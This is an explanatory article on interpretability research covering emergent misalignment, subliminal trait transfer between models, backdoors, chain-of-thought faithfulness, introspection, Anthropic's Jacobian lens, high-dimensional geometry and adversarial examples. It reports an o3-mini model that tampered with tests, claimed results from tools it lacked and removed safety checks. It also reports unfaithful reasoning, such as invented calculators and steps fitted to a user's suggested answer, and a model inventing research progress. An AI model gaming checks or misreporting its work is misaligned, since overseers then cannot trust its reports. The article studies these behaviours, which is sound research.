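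The researchers also found that the geometry of the original model helps to predict where the misalignment will appear. Before any fine-tuning, they averaged the model's activations for the training prompts to find a central point, then measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from it. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the centre drew more malicious answers. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking and 0 no relation. This figure is inflated because the researchers chose the best layer for each model and correlated averages over groups of up to 20 prompts rather than single prompts. For the advice datasets, but not for insecure code, open-ended questions also tended to lie closer to the centre, which could explain part of the pattern.

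Li, Dai and colleagues take these results as a rebuttal of the persona account. When they instructed the original models to act evil, malice showed no consistent relation to distance. That counts against the idea that fine-tuning switches the whole model into an evil character, but less against the narrower claim that it strengthens some features of such a character, since training could strengthen those features more for some prompts than for others.

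Two models may also share components without sharing every direction. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied three copies of a model with three billion weights, each fine-tuned on a different kind of harmful advice: medical, financial or sports. They ranked the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text, by their contribution to a misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. Replacing the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output reduced misaligned answers from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports copy. Replacing random heads in the same layers had a smaller effect. The experiment does not test whether a model fine-tuned on code would use the same heads,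 because all three datasets contained advice.

None of this explains why training produced a broad change rather than a narrow one. A model could fit the insecure-code data by learning only to write flawed code. A later paper by Soligo and colleagues, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), argues that the broad change is easier to induce. If so, it remains unexplained why earlier training left the model in a state where general malice is easier to learn. Steering shows what happens when someone pushes the model along a direction, but it can't explain why gradient descent pushed it that way.

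### A preference hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from training data in which people cannot find it. Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, for example that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, yet when asked for its favourite animal, it sometimes names the cat far more often than the original model does.

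The main control varies the student model, and the effect appears chiefly when teacher and student start from the same model. If the numbers contained an ordinary code for "cat", a different model might be expected to pick it up too. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) lists further evidence that the signal is not an ordinary message. Shuffling the numbers within the replies destroys it, as does paraphrasing in experiments that use text. The paper compares the teacher to a random network that turns a preference into slight shifts in its number choices, which only a network with the same structure can trace back to the preference.

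Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a much smaller network, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits. Besides one output for each of the ten digits, it has a few extra outputs that its training ignores. These still change because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student starts with the same initial weights as the teacher and learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs when both receive random noise. It sees no digits or labels during training, but afterwards it classifies digits much better than chance.

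### Why one small step points the right way

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. Their proof uses only the slopes that gradient descent already uses. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights that teacher and student share, and suppose training moves the teacher's weights to $\theta_0 + \Delta$. For simplicity, suppose also that the output is a single number. For any input, let $g$ be the list of slopes of that output, one per weight. If $\Delta$ is small, the teacher's output exceeds the student's by about $g \cdot \Delta$, the sum of each slope times the corresponding weight change.

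The student now takes one step to reduce half the squared difference between the outputs. With step size $\eta$, its weights change by

$$\delta = \eta\,(g \cdot \Delta)\,g$$

Multiplying this change by the teacher's change, weight by weight, and adding up gives

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\,(g \cdot \Delta)^2 \ge 0$$

Because a square cannot be negative, the student's step goes partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the input was. If the teacher's change was one small step that lowered some loss, such as its errors on digits, then the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, to a first approximation.

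For example, suppose there are two weights, the teacher's change is (0.3, 0.1), the slopes are (1, −2) and the step size is 0.1. The outputs differ by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the student's weights change by (0.01, −0.02). The second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the products of the teacher's and student's changes still have a positive sum, 0.003 − 0.002 = 0.001. When the student learns from many examples in one step, each contributes the square of its own output difference, so the contributions never cancel.

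If the student starts from different weights, the product is no longer a square. The student's slopes form a different list, $g'$, and the gap between the two outputs, $e$, depends mostly on the different starting points. The product becomes $\eta\, e\,(g' \cdot \Delta)$, which can be positive or negative, so the theorem requires a shared start.

The theorem guarantees very little about full training, though. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as valid only near the shared starting weights. As the weights move, the slopes change, and later steps may no longer follow the teacher. A larger change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal up to a point, but beyond that the student can reliably recover a smaller share of the change. The theorem also gives no minimum size for the effect, so a student could move in the right direction by too little to change any answer.

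### From one step to a steering vector

The theorem does not directly cover the cat experiment, because an instruction changes the teacher's activations but not its weights. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on activations. They measured the average shift in the residual stream caused by the instruction in the teacher and by fine-tuning in the student. During training, the student's shift lined up more and more with the teacher's. For students fine-tuned on numbers from a teacher with a neutral instruction, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

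The researchers then removed the vector from the teacher while the teacher generated numbers, and students trained on those numbers showed almost none of the preference. When the researchers instead replaced the teacher's instruction with the vector, students again acquired the preference from the numbers. In the trained student, restoring the original model's activations along the learned direction removed more than half of the preference. A single vector therefore accounts for most of the effect, though perhaps not all of it.

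This helps explain the role of the numbers. Adding a "cat" vector to a model's activations makes it talk about cats, but also slightly changes the probabilities of its next digits in a way specific to that model. The student can match those digits by learning the same vector, which makes it talk about cats too. A cat vector affects the digits differently in another model, so that model need not learn to talk about cats by imitating them.

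The account also predicts which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, Blank and colleagues found that students generally picked up preferences for the animals whose vectors could steer the original Qwen model, with a correlation of 0.75. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs failed to steer the model, and students did not pick up preferences for those animals.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it an artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. The addition's size, called its rank, limits how many independent directions it can use. In the open models they studied, the effect was weak at very low and very high ranks and vanished when training adjusted all the weights. The effect also depended on the surrounding text. In one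 setting, students named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same general instruction as the fine-tuning, but in 12.9% when the test had no instruction. The original model's rate was 8.9%.

Blank and colleagues agree that the language models they studied acquire preferences this way only under low-rank training. They also found that plain gradient descent, the method in the theorem, failed to install the vector because a few weights with very large slopes dominated each step. The effect occurred only with a common variant that rescales the step for each weight. So the one-step argument does not predict when transfer will happen in language models, even if it gives the basic reason why a shared start helps. But "artefact" may be too strong a word for the whole phenomenon, because Nief and colleagues note that the original team found stronger and more consistent effects in OpenAI's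 models, whose fine-tuning method is undisclosed.

### Neurons before and after fine-tuning

Both explanations assume that fine-tuning draws on something the model already contains, such as a villainous character or a liking for cats. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, researchers in an Anthropic programme, examined this neuron by neuron in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They worked with open models that show emergent misalignment, subliminal learning or backdoors (behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger). A neuron inside a transformer layer adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore compare what activates the same neuron, and what it adds, in the original and fine-tuned models.

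Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. This agrees with the persona account, in which training on bad advice strengthens a character the model had already learned to imitate. Their method needs no separately trained dictionary, and it also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. But the finding does not let anyone predict which neurons fine-tuning on a new dataset will reuse.

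### How far the results carry over to ordinary training

These experiments support causal claims that the reports on deployed systems, such as OpenAI's on sycophancy, could not. When Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed its stated purpose, the misalignment disappeared. Researchers can also repeat a run to see how much of the result is due to chance. Nief and colleagues usually generated each dataset six times with different random choices, and found that those choices affected the outcome more than the random choices made during fine-tuning did.

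This control requires artificial data. In practice, few developers would fine-tune a model on thousands of replies that are all wrong in the same way. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on text written by people, including real vulnerable code and wrong answers to mathematics questions. After they excluded models that had become incoherent, fewer than 1% of the answers were misaligned.

Narrow training may also make a model unusually easy to study. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that such training biases activations so strongly that they reveal its subject even on the first few tokens of unrelated text. A company's normal training mixes many subjects over a much longer period and might not leave such an obvious mark. Model size is another limit, because most of the 2026 follow-ups used open models with 3 to 32 billion weights,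 while GPT-4o was a large commercial model.

One of Wang and colleagues' experiments came closer to normal practice. They studied a model from the o3-mini family that had learned during reinforcement learning to cheat on programming tasks by tampering with the tests. By the end of training, it tried to cheat about 80% of the time. They compared it with a version trained on the same kinds of task with a stricter grader. That version hardly ever cheated. Both scored zero on the main test for misalignment, but the cheating model was more likely to claim results from tools it did not have and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task.

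## Whether a model can explain itself

People can ask a language model, unlike most machines, to explain its behavior. If its explanations were accurate, nobody would need to inspect activations to find out why it did something. But training on text rewards explanations that sound like the ones people write, whether or not they describe what happened inside the network. The cheating o3-mini model claimed results from tools it did not have, which is a reason to test a model's explanations before relying on them.

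### Two ways to add 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had worked this out, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Children learn this method at school, but the researchers found a different method inside the model.

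The researchers had trained a substitute for the model's blocks of neurons. It consists of 30 million features that are easier to interpret. They traced which features influenced which others on this problem and found two parallel paths. The descriptions of the features are the researchers' own.

| Stage | Rough path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
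| Looking up a combination | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, and the closest to 92 is 95. The rough path can therefore be off by up to 4 without changing the answer. Neither path carries a 1 from the ones to the tens, because the rough path estimates the whole sum.

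The features for the last digit also help the model add when the prompt doesn't ask for a sum. When the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it has to work out the year, which is 1959 plus 36. The feature for "6 plus 9" is active, and when the researchers replaced it with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the false report to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while gradient descent shaped how it adds, and nothing in training forced the two to match. Their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it could in principle have missed a carrying step. But they traced the answer in the same conversation where the model gave its explanation, and found the same two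 paths.

### Reasoning written before the answer

An explanation that a model gives after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. Many newer models, called reasoning models, write out their reasoning first, and this text (the chain of thought) can affect the answer because it becomes part of the model's input. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the answer.

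Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation behind three written explanations by Claude 3.5 Haiku, one faithful and two unfaithful. In the faithful one, the model found the square root of 0.64 by finding the root of 64. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot work out directly, and its written steps included a calculator it did not have. In the third, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the supposed calculation changed to produce that answer. The written steps looked like ordinary working in all three cases.

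In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (April 2025), researchers at Anthropic measured how often this happens by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. They put each question to a model with and without a hint, selected the cases in which the hint changed the answer, and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The rates were lower on a harder set of questions than on an easier one, by 44% for Claude and 32% for R1 in relative terms. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates at first, but they soon levelled off.

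These percentages depend heavily on the test, so no single figure describes how faithful a model is. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* used cues such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer D. When the cue changed R1's answer, R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model that was not trained to reason. Reasoning training seems to make models more likely to disclose such influences.

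Anthropic has since written in its reports on new models that hint tests no longer work because the models have stopped using the hints. Researchers who reran such tests say the tests mostly still work. If Anthropic is right, the newer models have not passed the test, since a model that ignores a hint has no influence from it to disclose.

METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that most safety work does not need a complete record of the model's reasoning. It recommends treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad, which a model uses for tasks that take memory or planning. A model can use a hint about a multiple-choice answer without writing anything down, because the hint requires no working out. On this view, the low rates in the hint tests are weak evidence about long calculations, where the model needs the scratchpad.

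### Inserting a concept and asking about it

A model can report a hint by rereading the prompt, so to test whether it has any access to its own activations, researchers need to plant something that appears nowhere in the text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first released in October 2025), Lindsey steered a model along the direction for a known concept, then asked whether it noticed an inserted thought and what the thought was about. Because the experimenter knows which concept was inserted, they can tell accurate reports from invented ones, which they cannot do from conversation alone.

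The models sometimes succeeded. A summary in Knowledge Atlas, a collection of research notes, puts Claude Opus 4.1's success rate at about 20% with the best layer and steering strength. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent", but false alarms are rare. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a later study of the same kind of test by Macar, Yang and colleagues, found moderate detection rates and no false alarms. Detection was strongest when the model was playing the assistant it had been trained to be, so the ability seems to come largely from the later stages of training.

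With rates like these, a model's "yes" is much stronger evidence than its "no". Suppose half of 100 trials contain an insertion, and the model detects 20% of the insertions with no false alarms. It will say "yes" in 10 trials and be right every time. It will say "no" in the other 90, but 40 of those contain an insertion, so a "no" lowers the probability of an insertion only from 50% to 44%.

A model that correctly answers "yes" may still describe what it detected incorrectly. Researchers found that large open models could often detect that something was unusual without being able to identify it. The models then tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple", and the wrong guesses came sooner than the right ones.

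A model can also detect an inserted concept and still deny it. *Latent Introspection* studied a model that denied any insertion in its replies, although its residual stream carried a clear signal of the insertion that faded only in the last layers. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection works raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false positives. Its reports still carried only 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been inserted, compared with about 3.17 bits for a perfect report on nine equally likely concepts.

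Training can also improve this skill. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a DeepSeek model with seven billion weights learned to name concepts that were briefly inserted as vectors, including some that were not used in that training. But an inserted vector is an artificial disturbance, and a model that can report one may still be unable to report how it adds numbers.

### A lens made of slopes

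In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (July 2026) propose an explanation of why models can report only some of their processing. They draw on global workspace theory from neuroscience. According to this theory, many specialised processes in the brain run outside awareness, and people can report something only once it enters a shared workspace that many of those processes can read. The researchers looked for something with the same function in Claude, and take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

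The Jacobian lens is a tool that finds a direction in the residual stream for every token in the model's vocabulary. A Jacobian is a table of slopes showing how much each output of a function changes when each input rises slightly. The exclusive-or network shows how slopes can reveal a feature's direction. Its output is $h_1 - 2h_2$, so the slopes with respect to the two hidden activations are 1 and −2, which are also the coordinates of the direction for "exactly one input is on".

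In a language model the slopes differ from one text to the next, so Gurnee and colleagues average them. For each layer $\ell$ they compute

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \quad \text{over 1,000 texts and all positions } t' \ge t$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is its last state at the same or a later position. The model turns its final state into a score for each token by multiplying it by a fixed matrix, $W_U$. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is therefore a direction belonging to one token. An activation that lies far along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average over many texts, to say "spider" now or later. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one text and leaves a general readiness to say the word.

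The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the directions together can span the whole space. The researchers therefore define the "J-space" by limiting how many directions can be combined. It contains every point that can be reached by adding positive amounts of a few directions, typically no more than 25. Geometrically, it is a huge collection of narrow cones. The part of an activation that lies in it never accounts for more than 10% of the variance.

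### What the model can and cannot report

The J-space is small but has a large influence on what the model says. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, "Soccer" appeared prominently in the lens before the model answered. They then swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions in the activations, and the model answered "Rugby". To test whether other directions had the same effect, they split the full representation of each concept into its J-space part, which held 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping only the J-space parts put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped only the rest.

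The lens is built from effects on the output, so some link between the J-space and what the model says was inevitable. More surprisingly, the J-space also holds steps the model never mentions. Given the phrase "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When researchers swap "spider" for "ant", the answer becomes 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

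Other processing does not depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

In another test, the model continued a text with lines of fixed width. It broke the lines at about the right place. No numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear. The model answered 46, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. So a question can bring into the J-space a result that the model was already using elsewhere. The two paths for adding 36 and 59 may be a similar case,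 where the model can report the sum but not the procedure, although this is a conjecture.

### Replications and the question of novelty

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on its global workspace paper. Among them were the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory that inspired the work. They wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), and Anthropic revised its paper partly in response to their questions. The most detailed independent check is Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory, but takes no strong view on the comparison with the brain.

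With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda repeated several experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Exchanging directions had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported. The experiments on intermediate words in another language succeeded, but those on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes or because Qwen is a weaker model. For questions that need an unspoken step, exchanging the final answer always worked better than exchanging the step. Exchanging the step may therefore change the answer without any two-step reasoning. If the direction for "Paris" is roughly the one for "France" plus a general direction for capitals, changing "France" changes "Paris" directly. Gurnee and colleagues have evidence against this explanation for Claude, where exchanging the step took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answer. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen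 could answer were too easy to show this difference.

Less formal attempts have also had mixed results. One programmer reproduced five of six main findings on four small Qwen and Gemma models, most clearly on the largest. Another found that the lens failed on GPT-2, a much older model. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, offers the lens for several families of open models. In its readout for Qwen, "spiders" ranks first for the question about webs.

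Parts of the method date back to 2020, when a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens, which applies the final scoring matrix directly to earlier layers, as if $J_\ell$ left everything unchanged. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) added a correction for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. Golden's *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) used a modified Jacobian to reproduce a model's prediction almost exactly, though only for one input at a time. Gurnee and colleagues discuss this work and also credit earlier researchers who used the logit lens to decode an unspoken step, then changed the answer by altering that step.

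They add two things to the lens, an average over many texts and the inclusion of later words. Nanda notes that versions limited to the current word score only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured gain comes from the later words. The lens is therefore a modest technical advance. The experiments that separate what a model can report from what it only uses have a stronger claim to novelty.

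### When self-reports can replace inspection

Information in the J-space does not always reach the reply. On questions such as whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap, Gurnee and colleagues made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer with an option it had earlier rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option. In a safety test, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results about Anthropic. The lens showed "fake" and "injection", but the model ignored the results and told the user about research progress it had invented. Lenses of this kind can also reveal when a model represents its situation as a possible test but does not mention this in its reply.

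Written reasoning is most trustworthy where the model depends on it. When the researchers suppressed the strongest J-space directions, Sonnet 4.5 lost much less accuracy on school math problems if it wrote out its steps than if it answered directly. They infer that the written steps did work that the J-space would otherwise do. Reading the steps can therefore replace some inspection of the model's internals for long calculations, but not for short answers whose reasons the model didn't need to write down.

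The lens is also incomplete. It identifies only concepts that fit in a single token, it does not show how "spider", "legs" and "eight" relate to one another, and some of its readouts make no sense to the researchers. Nanda expects false alarms and recommends it mainly for suggesting hypotheses. A model's own explanation should be used for that purpose at most. Researchers had to trace the calculation to learn that Claude 3.5 Haiku had not carried the 1.

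## The mathematics of spaces with thousands of dimensions

The villain direction in GPT-4o, the chess concepts in AlphaZero and the direction for "spider" in Claude are all in spaces with too many dimensions to picture. People's intuitions about space come from three dimensions. Many of them are badly wrong in thousands of dimensions, but short calculations give the right answers.

### Nearly every pair of directions is almost perpendicular

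The inner product of two vectors of length 1, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, equals the cosine of the angle between them. A simple way to make such vectors point in random directions is to toss a coin for each of the $d$ coordinates and set it to $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, a method that *Curse of Dimensionality, Dimension Reduction* (Oveis Gharan, 2021) uses in a proof. The inner product is then a sum of $d$ terms, each equally likely to be $+1/d$ or $-1/d$, and most of them cancel. The sum averages zero and its square averages $d \times 1/d^2 = 1/d$, so its typical size is $1/\sqrt{d}$.

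In three dimensions, the typical size of the cosine between two random vectors is 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) lists the widths of common language models, and the smallest LLaMA model has 4,096 dimensions. With that many dimensions, the typical size is 0.016, and the angle is within one degree of a right angle. Researchers can use this as a baseline for the similarities they report between directions in a network. A cosine of 0.8, like those Soligo's team found between misalignment directions, would be about 51 times the typical size for random vectors in 4,096 dimensions.

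A space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions that are all exactly perpendicular. Allowing a slight overlap changes this enormously. For two random vectors of the coin-toss kind, a standard inequality limits the chance that their cosine exceeds a tolerance $\varepsilon$ in either direction:

$$P(|\cos| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$$

Now draw $m$ vectors, which form $m(m-1)/2$ pairs. The chance that at least one pair overlaps too much cannot be greater than the sum of the chances for all the pairs. Mathematicians call this step a union bound. The sum is less than $m^2 e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$, which is at most 1 as long as

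$$m \le e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

If the chance of failure is below 1, some draw must succeed, so there is a set of $m$ directions with every cosine within the tolerance. For $d = 4{,}096$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the exponent is 10.24 and the formula guarantees about 28,000 directions. Doubling the tolerance to 0.2 quadruples the exponent and raises the guaranteed number to about $6 \times 10^{17}$.

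These figures are minimums, and the maximum can be much higher. With a tolerance of 0.05, the formula guarantees only 12 directions, although 4,096 perpendicular ones qualify. Luisto notes that the exact maximum depends on open problems about packing spheres and spacing points on a sphere.

The formula also doesn't show how a network uses the room. Luisto measured the cosines between the vectors that language models assign to their tokens before any processing. In the small version of GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, they averaged 0.27, whereas cosines between random vectors would average zero, with a typical size of 0.04. Token vectors are probably mixtures of several features, so the features might overlap less than the token vectors do. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks use the extra room to store more features than they have dimensions (superposition).

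### Distances and volumes

Suppose every coordinate of a point is a random number between 0 and 1. The squared distance between two such points is the sum of $d$ squared differences, one for each dimension. Each squared difference averages 1/6, so the total averages $d/6$. Because the differences vary independently, large and small ones balance out. In three dimensions the squared distance averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.34, so some pairs of points are close and others far apart. In 4,096 dimensions it averages 683, with a standard deviation of only 12.6, so nearly every pair of points is about 26 units apart.

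In high dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies just under its surface. Shrinking the radius of a ball in $d$ dimensions by 1% multiplies its volume by $0.99^d$, which removes about 3% of the volume in three dimensions but leaves only about one part in $10^{18}$ in 4,096 dimensions. A ball that touches every face of a cube fills about half of the cube in three dimensions and almost none of it in twenty, because nearly all the cube's volume is then towards its corners.

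| | 3 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cosine between random directions | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Standard deviation of squared distance, relative to its average | 68% | 26% | 1.8% |
| Share of a ball's volume within 1% of its surface | 3% | 18% | almost 100% |
| Share of a cube filled by the largest ball inside it | 52% | 0.000002% | effectively 0 |

A new input to a neural network may therefore have no close neighbours among the training examples. If a million training examples lay at random in a three-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the nearest one to a new point would typically be about 0.006 away, less than 1% of the average distance. In a 4,096-dimensional cube with the same side length, the nearest of a million would be about 25 away, roughly 4% less than the average distance.

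### Why real data are less scattered

Photographs and sentences are nothing like random points. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, and most strings of words make no sense. One way to count the dimensions that a set of points really fills is the participation ratio. It uses the variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$ of the points along perpendicular axes chosen to fit the data:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

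If the points vary equally along two axes and not at all along the others, the ratio is 2. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a ratio of about 20 for photographs of a single kind of object or scene, although each photograph consists of 150,528 numbers.

Halving the distance from a new point to its nearest neighbour takes roughly $2^d$ times as many training examples, where $d$ is the number of dimensions the data fill. For 20 dimensions, that is about a million times as many. For 4,096, the multiplier has more than 1,200 digits.

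But having few dimensions does not help with every kind of closeness. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, studied how often a new input falls inside the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of the examples. For random points in a $d$-dimensional ball, a theorem shows that a new point is likely to fall inside only if there are at least about $2^{d/2}/d$ examples, which is about 11 trillion when $d = 100$. The researchers then tested ImageNet images, using the 512 activations that a trained network computes for each. When they kept 10 activations, chosen at random, 90% of new images fell inside the hull of a million training images. With 20 activations the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

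They also found that data on a curve, which is one-dimensional, can need just as many examples if the curve bends through many dimensions. The number needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data. For example, a new point on a circle always lies outside the hull of the other points on it, even if one of them is very close. So a network may technically be extrapolating on almost every input and still have similar examples to rely on. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that whether an input lies inside the hull is a poor guide to whether a model will get it right.

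### Small changes that add up

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that networks are vulnerable to such inputs because they are too linear, and that a plain weighted sum is enough to cause the problem. When researchers first described adversarial examples in image classifiers, some had suspected that the networks were too non-linear.

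Suppose a classifier decides according to whether the weighted total of its $n$ input values is positive. An attacker may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$. The most effective attack raises every input that has a positive weight and lowers every input that has a negative one. Each change then pushes the total the same way, and the total shifts by

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

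where $m$ is the average size of a weight. Let $\varepsilon$ and $m$ both be 0.01. With 3 inputs the shift is 0.0003. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 150,528 inputs, and the shift is about 15, though no single value has changed by more than 0.01. Making all the weights smaller would not protect the classifier, because the ordinary total would shrink by the same factor.

Random noise of the same strength does far less harm. If every weight has size 0.01 and each input goes up or down by 0.01 at random, the effects mostly cancel and the total typically shifts by only 0.04. The attack shifts the total 388 times as far, a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs, 150,528. As before, this is because a random change is almost perpendicular to the weights, whereas the attacker lines up the change with them as closely as the limit allows.

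Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by a quarter of the range from white to black raised the error rate to 99%. People can see the change but can still read the digits. To choose the changes for neural networks, the researchers used the slope of the loss with respect to each input, computed by backpropagation, in place of the weights. One network then misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

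The linear account has weaknesses. A ReLU network is made up of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports an exact check in which the line from an image to its adversarial version crossed many of them, more than lines in random directions did. The linear account assumes that both images lie in the same piece. High dimension cannot be the whole cause either. When Goodfellow and colleagues included adversarial examples in training, the same kind of network misclassified only 17.9% of them, though it had as many inputs as before. The arithmetic explains how tiny changes can add up to a large one, but not why ordinary training leaves a network so vulnerable to them.

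### Patterns that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gave a different explanation. Photographs contain faint patterns that people don't notice. These patterns help predict what a photograph shows, but a tiny change to the image can reverse them. Training only for accuracy doesn't favor ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts "cat" just as well, so the network learns both. An attacker can then change the network's prediction by altering the texture without changing the ears.

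Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, the researchers picked a new class at random, changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary network put the photograph in that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the result looked like thousands of mislabelled pictures, such as dogs labelled "cat". The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained normally. Since the visible objects no longer matched the labels, the network must have learned mostly from the tiny changes, and what it learned also worked on ordinary photographs.

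In a harder version of the experiment, the new class depended on the old one, so every dog might be labelled a cat, for example. A network that learned from the visible objects would learn consistently wrong answers, but the new network still got 43.7% of ordinary photographs right. The account also explains why one adversarial example often fools several networks, because networks trained separately on similar data tend to learn the same faint patterns.

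Ilyas and colleagues did not say that fragile patterns cause all adversarial examples, and a footnote mentions some built by Preetum Nakkiran that do not use them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiments with similar results (62.0% and 33.4%) and then measured how common each kind of adversarial example is. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting weights. An altered image that also changes the copies' answers probably exploits a pattern in the data, while one that has little effect on the copies exploits a quirk of one set of weights, which the researchers call a bug.

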